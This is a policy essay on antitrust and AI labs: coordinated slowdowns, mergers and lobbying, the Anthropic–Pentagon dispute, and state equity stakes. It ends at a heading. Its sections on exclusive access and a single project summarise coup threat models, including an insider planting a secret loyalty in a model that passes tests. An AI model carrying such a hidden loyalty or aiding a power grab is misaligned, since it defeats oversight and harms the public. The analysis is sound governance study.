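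On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and doesn't claim that their safety concerns are false. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs may fail, because executives can publicly favor a joint slowdown without agreeing to one. Whatever the result, the suit gives other companies' lawyers a concrete reason to advise silence.

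Meserole's testimony suggests that the caution is already hindering useful cooperation. He said that the Forum's members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to recognise distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article acknowledges that some of the reluctance may have other causes, such as personal rivalries. The article is not neutral, since its writers helped to develop the legislation it recommends.

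### Guidance or an exemption

The agencies could remove some of the uncertainty without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the objection of Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reported. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

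The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not help with a pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for collective safety work than people debating a waiver suggest. That is probably right for testing and shared warnings, but much less so for a joint decision to delay models.

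In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to close that gap. The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance on listed dangers, including stolen models, AI assistance with weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. They could also agree to delay training or release if they first described the danger and the scope of the delay in writing to the head of the Antitrust Division.

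Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had a purpose other than safety. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the dangers overall, for instance by helping a less careful rival catch up. However, the express ban on using the exemption to fix prices or divide markets covers only the sharing of information and assistance. The public would have to rely on the requirement of an exclusive safety purpose to prevent companies from using delays in these ways. The companies' written notices to the department would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders might never learn what they contained.

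Much of Washington distrusts the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of labs that asked for regulation and antitrust exemptions together. The Trump administration has called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Large labs could profit from a slowdown by saving money on training and keeping their lead over newcomers.

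Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, which would also settle the antitrust question because companies obeying a legal order to pause are not conspiring. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted only a handful of people, so this is not a survey of expert opinion.

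The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under antitrust law. Two labs that merged could therefore pause all their work together, while two separate labs that agreed to a six-month pause could face a class action. The merger would still have to survive review, and the Court said in 1963 that wider social benefits cannot save a merger that harms competition. But a reviewer who believed that consolidation improves safety, or found that argument useful, could let the merger proceed by allowing the waiting period to expire.

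## Whether consolidation concentrates power, and what a state owner adds

A merged lab that never had a serious accident could still have too much power. Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can act without effective checks from others. In the AI industry, this concentration could take three forms, and a merger can increase one of them without affecting the others.

Market power lets a company charge more than a competitive price, or sell a worse product, without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable. Rivals and newcomers limit this power, and merger review exists to preserve them. Political influence lets a company change laws and regulatory decisions through lobbying, donations or personal access. Opposing lobbies, journalists and voters limit it. Control is the most extreme form of power, in which a small group seizes or keeps power over a country by using AI for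 work that would otherwise need thousands of willing people. The refusal of some of those people has been one of the main protections against this.

A court can break up a monopoly, and voters can replace politicians who were unduly influenced by lobbyists, but a group that had seized power could prevent both. Merger reviewers look almost entirely at market power, not at whether a merged lab would have too much influence in Congress or too great a lead in military AI.

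Some people object to concentrated power even when its holders behave well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person ever does. On this view, a lab with a kind and sensible owner would still be a problem if nobody could stop the owner from later abusing that power. People who judge only by results will care more about how likely abuse is.

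### Do merged companies lobby more?

Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in 1914 that companies with market power would also try to gain political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested this on American companies from 1999 to 2017.

A merged company will usually lobby more than the buyer did alone because it is larger. To account for this, the researchers treated companies that would eventually merge as a single "composite firm" from the start. If one company spent $300,000 on lobbying before the merger and the other $100,000, the composite firm spent $400,000, and only spending above that counts as an increase. The researchers grouped more than 15,000 companies into about 12,000 composite firms, about a tenth of which contained a merger between companies in the database. They also adjusted for revenue and for changes over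 time that affected all companies.

They expected an increase because competition reduces the reward for lobbying. If an industry wins a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out, rival companies lose part of the gain by undercutting each other, while a single company keeps more of it and so will spend more on lobbying for the rule.

In one model, two companies sell the same product at a price of A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the strength of the protective rule and Q is the total amount they sell. Each unit costs 1 to make. The two companies together earn 2(A + R − 1)²/9, whereas a monopoly earns (A + R − 1)²/4, so a little extra protection is worth 12.5% more to the monopoly than to the two rivals combined. The regulator prefers R = 0 and needs wR²/2 in compensation to set a higher R, where w measures how much the regulator minds. With A = 2 and w = 1, the rivals spend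 0.32 on lobbying and get protection of 0.8, while the monopoly spends 0.5, or 56% more, and gets protection of 1.

To estimate the real effect of merging, the researchers compared composite firms before and after mergers. They also used merger waves, periods when many companies in an industry merge at once. A company that earned most of its revenue in such an industry was more likely to merge for reasons largely unrelated to its political plans. The table shows the change associated with one merger.

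| Outcome | Before-and-after comparison | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Company's lobbying, per half-year | $69,000 to $74,000 more | $142,000 to $179,000 more |
| Chance of having started an in-house lobbying team | 1.5 points higher | 6.7 to 7.3 points higher |
| Donations by the company's political action committee, per half-year | $3,900 to $4,500 more | $9,400 to $11,100 more |
| Lobbying by the industry's trade associations, per half-year | $154,000 to $209,000 more | No estimate |

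The donation results are statistically weak in both columns, but the lobbying results are much stronger. Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in lobbying spending at 15 to 35% of what merging firms spent on average. However, their descriptive figures show that merging firms spent an average of $334,000 per half-year, which would make the increase 21 to 54%. The difference may arise because long-lived companies appear in more periods of the data and so count for more in one of the averages.

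The effect was larger for big companies and for mergers within an industry. In the before-and-after comparison, a merger added about $83,000 per half-year when all the merging companies had the same industry code, compared with about $51,000 when they had five different codes. The increases also tended to last. Once a company had set up its own lobbying team, it used the team in 87% of the remaining half-years.

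Companies choose when to merge, so neither method settles whether the mergers caused the extra lobbying. The merger-wave method has a further problem, because a change in regulation can both set off a wave of mergers and give companies a reason to lobby. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the before-and-after comparison with controls for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year, and they got similar results. They also considered whether merged companies lobbied more because they attracted hostile attention. Executives did not spend more time discussing political risk with investors after a merger, which counts against that explanation. In a separate study, Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani found no strong link between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was.

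None of this shows that the extra lobbying changed any law. The amounts are also small for a frontier AI developer, which probably has a lobbying team already and could afford a much bigger one.

The researchers acknowledge that companies with opposite interests sometimes lobby against each other, and for AI this may matter more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger rules. If the two companies merged, they might spend less in total, but lawmakers would lose one side of the argument and political influence would be more concentrated.

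### How influence could ease the next merger

In their summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) describe "a feedback loop where market power fuels political power", which in turn strengthens a company's market position. Applied to mergers, this would mean that a merger gives a company more influence, which helps it win approval for another merger and gain still more influence.

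The increase in lobbying is evidence for the first step. Evidence for the second comes from the merger review studies described earlier, in which companies that were well connected or lobbied heavily tended to have easier reviews. Nobody has followed the same companies through both steps, and the size of the loop is unknown.

Cowgill and colleagues found little increase in lobbying in the six months before a merger, even among deals large enough to need a filing. This counts against the simplest version of a loop between mergers and lobbying, in which companies spend more to get a particular deal through. It fits the finding by Fidrmuc and colleagues that long-term lobbying habits mattered more than extra spending just before a deal. If there is such a loop, it probably works through permanent lobbying teams, which a company sets up after one merger and still has when it proposes the next.

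The loop also can have little effect in ordinary industries, because the agencies clear almost every merger anyway. Influence can change the outcome only when approval is in doubt. It would be in doubt for a merger between two leading labs, and the merged company might then want to buy a chip designer or a cloud provider.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed cooperation, and the attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a would-be dictator would no longer need those people to cooperate.

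"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone inside a lab could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would pass its tests and later serve that person in a crisis. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power until nobody could resist them.

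The number of labs affects some parts of this argument much more than others.

| Step in the argument | How far it depends on the number of labs |
|---|---|
| AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials | Hardly at all; it depends on technical progress and on whether governments use the systems |
| A leader installs systems that obey only that leader | Somewhat; with several suppliers, the leader needs a willing one for each important system |
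| An insider hides a loyalty in a model | In both directions; more labs have more insiders, but rivals can also examine the model |
| A small group has capabilities that nobody else has | Strongly; a rival with a similar model ends the exclusivity |
| The group acts before others can catch up | Strongly; it depends on the leader's head start |

The last two steps depend on both the number of labs and the gaps between them. Suppose the second-best lab is three months behind the leader and the third is nine months behind. If the leader buys the second lab, its lead grows from three months to nine, although only one competitor has disappeared. If the second and third labs merge instead, the lead stays at three months or shrinks.

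A longer lead may make a careful lab safer, as the previous section explained, but it would also give anyone who wanted to misuse its model more time before another developer had an equivalent. A reviewer who approved the leader's purchase of its closest rival would therefore be relying on the character of the people in charge.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably made everyone safer by limiting access to their models for finding security holes, but this also left each company and its chosen partners with a capability that others lacked. The coup argument concerns a much greater advantage held for longer, with no outsiders watching.

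No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the argument rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. Its central assumption is that someone could gain a large enough lead. Davidson and his colleagues think this could happen if AI automated AI research, because a lab slightly ahead could use its better models to improve faster than its rivals. If leads stay at a few months and armed forces keep people in the chain of command, exclusive access to a model would be much less dangerous.

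### One project and the replies

In a Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson make a tentative case against a single Western AI project because they think it would concentrate power. They argue that it would have more resources than any one of several competing projects would, and no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Competition pushes labs to offer better models to more people at lower prices, so a monopoly might leave everyone else with much weaker tools than its own staff had.

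They also argue that a single project would become closer to the government. A president has limited time, so each project would get more attention if there were fewer of them. In their view the government and the project would then no longer be independent centres of power. This could begin well before only one lab was left, since a president can deal personally with three chief executives more easily than with ten.

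People who favour a single project can reply that good design would solve much of the problem. Hadshar and Davidson describe a version in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then gives many companies access to nearly its best models so that they can adapt them and compete for customers. They have not seen a plan that convinces them, because a project with enormous power could ignore its own rules. A monopoly could withhold access simply by changing its policy, whereas a lab in a competitive market would lose money by withholding its products. But competition is not a permanent safeguard either, since a leading lab could pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered.

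Whether a single project is better than several depends partly on how likely a person thinks AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. For someone who put the risk of losing control at 10%, the single project would remove one point of risk and add two, so several projects would be better. For someone who put it at 50%, the single project would remove five points and be the better choice. Hadshar and Davidson say they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain their conclusion.

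A third reply is that centralisation will happen anyway, so people should focus on making it go well. The rising cost of training runs does favour fewer developers. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that if the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also work closely with several companies, as they do in defence contracting.

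An ordinary merger raises a milder version of the same problem. If five labs become four, customers and whistleblowers still have other labs to turn to. The danger increases sharply when only two or three are left, because they can more easily coordinate, openly or tacitly, and a government can more easily make all of them comply.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 showed what having several suppliers can and cannot prevent. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's Claude models helped the department with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

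The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in the statement of 26 February that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to the weapons was practical, since he thought current AI was too unreliable.

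Amodei described these as the only two exceptions, though Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic also prohibited "lethal" or "kinetic" military uses. The accounts may describe overlapping restrictions in different terms, but Anthropic had an interest in making its demands sound modest.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to comply, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. By Amodei's account, the department threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over private production. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

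The department did apply the label, which kept Claude out of military systems and stopped defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

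The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, a lawyer predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

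There is a serious argument for the department's position. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it uses force. If Anthropic had been the only lab with a good enough model, its chief executive could have decided what the American military was able to do with AI. The presence of other suppliers limited that power. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose its contractors, and he offered to help it move to another provider.

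The availability of other suppliers also weakened Anthropic's refusal. On the evening of the deadline, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified network. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The publicity around Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI obtain those limits, though nobody outside the talks can tell. If the department had found a supplier that required no limits, Anthropic could not have prevented the deal.

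A calculation with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a government makes an improper demand and each lab independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The government fails only if every lab refuses. The public finds out if the government asks every lab and at least one refuses and says so.

| Number of labs | Chance that every lab refuses | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
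| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 13% | 88% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |

With more labs, refusals are less likely to prevent misuse, but the public is more likely to learn of the demand. Whether that knowledge helps depends on the courts, Congress and the press. A merger that reduces four labs to three changes both probabilities only slightly. In reality, the labs would watch one another, and some might be less willing to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

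A single lab would not necessarily be better able to resist government pressure, because a government that depends on one supplier has much more reason to use the Defense Production Act or take the company over than a government that can switch to another supplier.

### When the customer also owns shares

The US government was already Anthropic's customer and had legal power over what the company could sell, but it held no Anthropic shares during the dispute. The table shows what each role allows a government to do to a lab.

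| Role | What the government can do | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Take its business elsewhere | The department stopped using Claude |
| Authority | Restrict whom the lab may supply, or compel it to produce | The department barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work and threatened compulsion |
| Owner with votes | Choose directors, who can replace the management | Nothing, because the government had no shares |

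A small nonvoting stake would not have changed much. A government that owned 5% of Anthropic would have lost a little by blacklisting it, and one with 5% of a competitor would have gained a little. Even if the competitor had won the whole $200 million contract and all of it had been profit, the government's share would have been only $10 million. The suspicion of a conflict of interest would have been a bigger problem than the financial incentive, since Anthropic could have argued in court that the department was punishing a rival of a company the government partly owned.

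Votes would matter much more. A government with half of them could elect directors who accepted "any lawful use", without having to threaten anyone, and the directors could replace a chief executive who objected. The public might never hear of the disagreement, because it would take place in a boardroom. Anthropic sued the government, but a lab the government controlled would be unlikely to do so. Other shareholders could sue over decisions that cost them money, but allowing military surveillance would probably be profitable.

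State control of one lab could make the others irrelevant as a check. With four labs, the calculation above gives a 94% chance that at least one refuses and speaks out, but only if the government has to ask all of them. A government that controlled a compliant lab could send every questionable request there, and the other three might never know, even if they were entirely independent.

A state owner would also weaken a safeguard against coups. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single lab's insiders can compromise all of them. If the state held half the votes in every large lab, as the Sanders bill proposes, several companies would still compete for customers, and measures of market concentration might show no problem. But one government could direct all the labs on the matters where independence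 counts most. Merger reviewers would see nothing wrong, because no lab had bought another.

### The case for public votes

Supporters of public ownership can answer that unelected people already control these companies. Elon Musk held most of the votes at SpaceX when it bought xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. A lab leader could most plausibly build secret loyalties into a model where nobody inside the company can overrule that leader. A public shareholder with a seat on the board could ask what the lab was training, see documents that regulators might not know to request, and vote against a reckless release or a merger meant to entrench the founder.

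Private checks can also be weak. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman took him back after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Directors who represented the public would not depend on the company's investors in the same way, and might have held out longer. They would also represent customers, workers and people who never use AI. All of these groups bear some of the risks, and ordinary shareholders have little reason to protect them.

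This argument is strongest against the power of lab owners. It does little about the power of governments, and public votes could make that problem worse if the president could choose how to cast them. The commission that would run Sanders's fund might not protect it from the White House, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the commission's members. The president, who already commands the armed forces and appoints the heads of the competition agencies, would then also have influence over the labs' boards.

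A smaller voting stake might keep some of the benefit with less of the danger. If a public body held 10% of the votes and one seat on a board of nine, its director could raise the alarm about a secret project but could not force the company to accept a military contract. The director would owe duties to the company, including confidentiality, which would limit what the public learned. And a chief executive who wanted government contracts, or approval for a merger, might give that director's opinions much more weight than one vote in nine.

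## How to keep a government with a stake from judging its own case

The surest safeguard is for the government to own no shares in the labs. On 10 November 2026, a coalition ranging from Demand Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right urged Congress not to let the Defense Department buy into private companies. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes*, the groups warned that ownership creates conflicts of interest in later contracts and argued that a statute permitting it would not remove them. Members of Congress would have to guess how much of a budget request met a military need and how much protected an earlier investment. Anyone reading a merger decision would likewise have to guess how much of it protected the government's stake.

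Others accept government stakes but want rules for them. *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (Williams, 2026) reported in June that senators were proposing limits on the Pentagon's holdings. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) says Congress had told the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital that it had no legal authority to seek equity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* says Congress should define when the government may take a stake and guard against conflicts of interest and political patronage.

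### Limits on the stake

Non-voting shares would stop a government from electing a lab's directors or voting for a merger that its own agencies were still reviewing, but they would not change its financial gain.

The Intel stake comes close to this model, because the Commerce Department normally has to vote as the board recommends. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists three exceptions. The department may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, hamper Intel's ability to meet its obligations under it, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. An official could argue that selling Intel to a foreign chipmaker would seriously damage that relationship, so the government may be free to vote as it likes on the mergers it cares about most. Non-voting shares would avoid this problem but not another. Intel warned investors that the stake, combined with the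 government's power over the laws that affect the company, might substantially limit future deals, partly because other companies might not want to take part.

Norway is the usual model for keeping politicians away from a state's shares. Its Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil revenue and owns on average 1.5% of all the world's listed companies, according to Hiru News' *Mighty Norway wealth fund warns of erosion in shareholder rights*. The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund. Under its *Investment Mandate* (2019), the bank chooses investments and votes independently of the finance ministry, aims for the highest possible return and may hold no more than 10% of a company's voting shares. Politicians decide the broad strategy, such as how much of the money goes into shares. The ministry says in *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) that the fund "is not a political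 instrument".

Norway's global fund may not buy shares in companies headquartered in Norway, so Norwegian competition officials seldom judge a deal between companies the fund partly owns. This rule does the most to protect merger review, though it gets less attention. A separate fund invests in Norway, also at arm's length, but it held only about 2% of the two funds' combined money at the end of 2024. An American fund created to hold shares in American labs could not ban domestic holdings without defeating its purpose.

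The government could put its shares under independent management. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* contrasts the funds of Norway and Singapore, which are backed by legislation, with the improvised American stakes. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the managers of a new American fund. Congress might follow Norway, whose central bank manages its fund, and give the shares to the Federal Reserve. The president cannot dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors at will, but the Supreme Court might not extend that exception to people managing AI shares.

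Even a fully independent manager would solve only part of the problem. The manager could not call the reviewers on a minister's behalf, and the minister could not vote the shares, but the president would still see the share price and could still dismiss the reviewers. Norwegian politicians also keep the power to change the rules. In November 2025 parliament voted openly to suspend the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed them, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell large American technology companies.

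### Equal holdings, or a levy

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a plan, reportedly floated by Sam Altman, under which leading AI companies would each give the government a 5% stake. If an official's decision moved $1 billion of profit from one lab to another, the state would lose $50 million on the first and gain $50 million on the second. If a merger raised the labs' combined profit by $1 billion, the state would gain $50 million with no offsetting loss. Equal stakes therefore remove the incentive to favour one lab over another, but the state keeps an interest in the whole industry's profits, which was the strongest temptation in the worked example.

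The stakes also might not stay equal. If one lab raised money by issuing a quarter more shares, the state's 5% would shrink to 4%, and the state would again gain when business moved to the other labs. The plan also leaves out labs that have not joined, so a state with a stake in every established lab but not in a new one would profit if the established labs kept the newcomer small or bought it cheaply.

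Requiring the fund to sell its AI shares gradually and invest in a broad range of companies would reduce these problems, because the fund would then also own shares in the labs' customers. Norway's 2019 mandate limited any single company to 1.5% of its fund. Until the sales were complete, however, the state would want a high price for its remaining shares, as European governments did when they privatised their telephone companies.

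A cash levy would raise money without making the state a shareholder, so officials would have no votes in the companies and no share price to claim credit for. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) uses "levy" differently, for Senator Sanders's plan, under which companies would pay in shares. Britain has had a cash levy on the extra profits of North Sea oil and gas producers since 2022.

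The state's incentive depends on what the levy is charged on. A levy on profits, like ordinary corporate tax, brings in more when a merger raises them. In the worked example, the merger cuts the industry's total sales from 0.80 to 0.75 units, so a small charge on each unit sold would bring in about 6% less after the merger. That would give the state a slight reason to oppose it. However, customers would bear some of the charge, and labs would owe it even in years when they lost money.

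Anthropic has chosen an arrangement with no state ownership. It announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that, if stockholders agreed, it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that the company owns. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. Since the Treasury would gain nothing from the fund, the government would have no financial stake in a merger. The company has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But it says the fund might make large donations or pay specific groups directly, and the company chooses those groups. A lab awaiting a merger decision could choose a cause that the president liked. This conflict of interest would differ from the one state shares create, and it would be harder to measure.

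### Limits on the reviewers

Recusal, in which an official hands a case to someone else, works well when the conflict is personal. Makan Delrahim, who headed the Antitrust Division in President Trump's first term, stepped aside from its investigation of Google in 2020. Years earlier he had lobbied for Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick. If the Treasury owns the shares, nobody suitable can take over, because every federal reviewer works for the government, which is the owner.

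A barrier between the officials who manage the shares and those who review mergers would be more useful. The principles that governed the General Motors stake did not include one. The barrier would have to cover many offices because, as Schena points out, federal agencies have invested independently of one another. Each would also have to publish its holdings so that outsiders could tell which reviews the barrier applied to. The barrier would stop a commerce secretary from privately pressing the reviewers, but not a president, who commands both groups of officials.

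If American agencies had to publish reasons for clearing a deal, as British and European authorities do, officials could no longer help a company by letting the waiting period expire without explanation. Explaining every reported deal would waste a lot of time, so Congress could limit the duty to deals in which the government owns shares in a merging company or one of its rivals. It would also have to relax the rule that keeps companies' filings secret. Reviewers who wanted to help a company could still write plausible reasons, especially about what belongs in the market, but they would have to commit to a market definition that lawyers could cite against them in later cases.

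A log of contacts would show who tried to influence the decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required something similar. In most of its proceedings, anyone who makes an oral argument to its decision-makers must file a public summary, usually within two business days. In the Juniper case, the companies had to disclose their contacts only once there was a settlement, and HPE left some out. A log that officials kept from the day of the filing would be harder to evade, and it should include calls from other parts of the government. But it would not show when an official, without being asked, did what they guessed the president wanted.

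Courts could also examine settlements more closely. Congress could extend the Tunney Act to the FTC and let a judge reject a settlement if the companies hid contacts with the government. A judge would still have to decide whether the terms were adequate, and experts can disagree about that. Freshfields's *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026) describes the software licence in the Juniper settlement as close in effect to selling part of the business. The firm advises merging companies, but its view is reasonable.

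Judges also have limited power over prosecutors. In 2025 the Justice Department asked to drop its corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a criminal case, which the Tunney Act does not require for merger cases. Judge Dale Ho strongly criticised the department's reasons but concluded that he could not force it to prosecute. A similar rule for mergers would expose a suspicious dismissal but might not prevent it. Letting state attorneys general take over an abandoned case would do more.

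### The industry's case for speed

Companies also complain that merger review takes too long. The most relevant example is *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), published by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies that has received much of its funding from Apple. The paper puts the average length of a significant American merger investigation at 12.3 months in 2025, compared with 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. A model can be out of date within months, so a start-up that needs a buyer's computing power may not survive the wait. ACT also points to Verisk's planned purchase of the software company AccuLynx, which the companies abandoned in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the deal's deadline.

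ACT wants Congress to set deadlines for second requests, make early termination permanent and require agencies to count the cost of delay. A merger between two leading labs is a poor example of the harm from delay, since neither would be a start-up short of computing power. Still, a deadline would stop officials from delaying a review to hurt a company they disliked.

Without other safeguards, a deadline after which mergers are approved automatically would also make favouritism easier, because a conflicted agency could let a deal through by working slowly. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons as well would avoid this, because officials could no longer approve a merger without explaining why. ACT's other proposals, including withdrawing the 2023 merger guidelines, would weaken scrutiny of large mergers, whoever reviewed them.

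### Second reviewers

Other authorities can correct a biased approval because any one of them may be able to stop the deal. But if an American official unfairly opposes a merger, foreign clearance does not help the companies, and they have to rely on an American judge.

State attorneys general are probably the best-placed second reviewers. The president cannot dismiss them, most are elected, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1990 that states can win the break-up of a merged company. Their record of challenging federally approved mergers is less encouraging. New York, California and other states sued to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint. They lost in 2020, and the judge gave weight to the conclusions of the Justice Department, which had settled with the companies, and the FCC, which had supported the deal. If a conflicted agency publishes its reasons for approving a merger, the companies will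 quote those in court as well.

States can also have money at stake. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic's shares. Attorneys general do not usually run those plans, and the shares would be a small part of the plans' holdings, but a governor balancing a budget would notice if a lawsuit cut the shares' value.

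Private companies can also sue, and one has undone a merger that the Justice Department let pass. In 2012 JELD-WEN, a door maker, bought a competing supplier of the moulded panels that cover doors. The department investigated and took no action. Steves and Sons, a smaller door maker that bought these panels, sued in 2016 and persuaded a jury that the merger was illegal. In 2021 an appeals court upheld an order requiring JELD-WEN to sell a factory. Customers of an AI lab could bring a similar case, but competitors would find it harder, because the law does not let a company sue merely because a merger has given it a stronger rival.

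The appeals court ruled nine years after JELD-WEN's purchase. A factory can still be separated after that long, but two labs that had trained joint models for even one year would be much harder to separate.

The UK and EU authorities can act against a foreign merger if the companies do enough business in the UK or EU. This outside review can work well when a government owns shares in both companies. In 2006 Norway held about 71% of the oil company Statoil and 44% of Norsk Hydro, and its government supported Statoil's merger with Hydro's oil business. The European Commission, over which Norwegian ministers had no power, reviewed the deal under an agreement that extends EU competition rules to Norway and approved it in 2007.

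The United States has no such agreement and can put pressure on foreign reviewers. Freshfields notes that the administration has raised the possibility of trade measures against countries whose antitrust enforcement it sees as aimed at American firms. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. If the government held a stake in the labs, it would have another reason to make such threats, because a foreign prohibition would cost the Treasury money. European officials might sensibly allow a merger of California labs to avoid a tariff on cars.

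Foreign authorities answer to their own governments too. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the chair of the CMA with a former head of Amazon's UK business, and in May they told the authority to put more weight on growth. ACT reports that the CMA prohibited no mergers in 2025, for the first time since 2017, though there may have been fewer harmful deals that year. Several governments with merger authorities, including Britain's and Singapore's, also invest in AI. A foreign review may also serve strategic aims. In April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore. ACT links the intervention to the company's strategic importance.

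Because these conflicts differ from country to country, authorities are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. Britain may want to protect its own start-ups, while the US government may want its shares to rise. Pressure from the US government could weaken that safeguard by giving every authority a reason to approve a merger.

### Safety and power in the legal test

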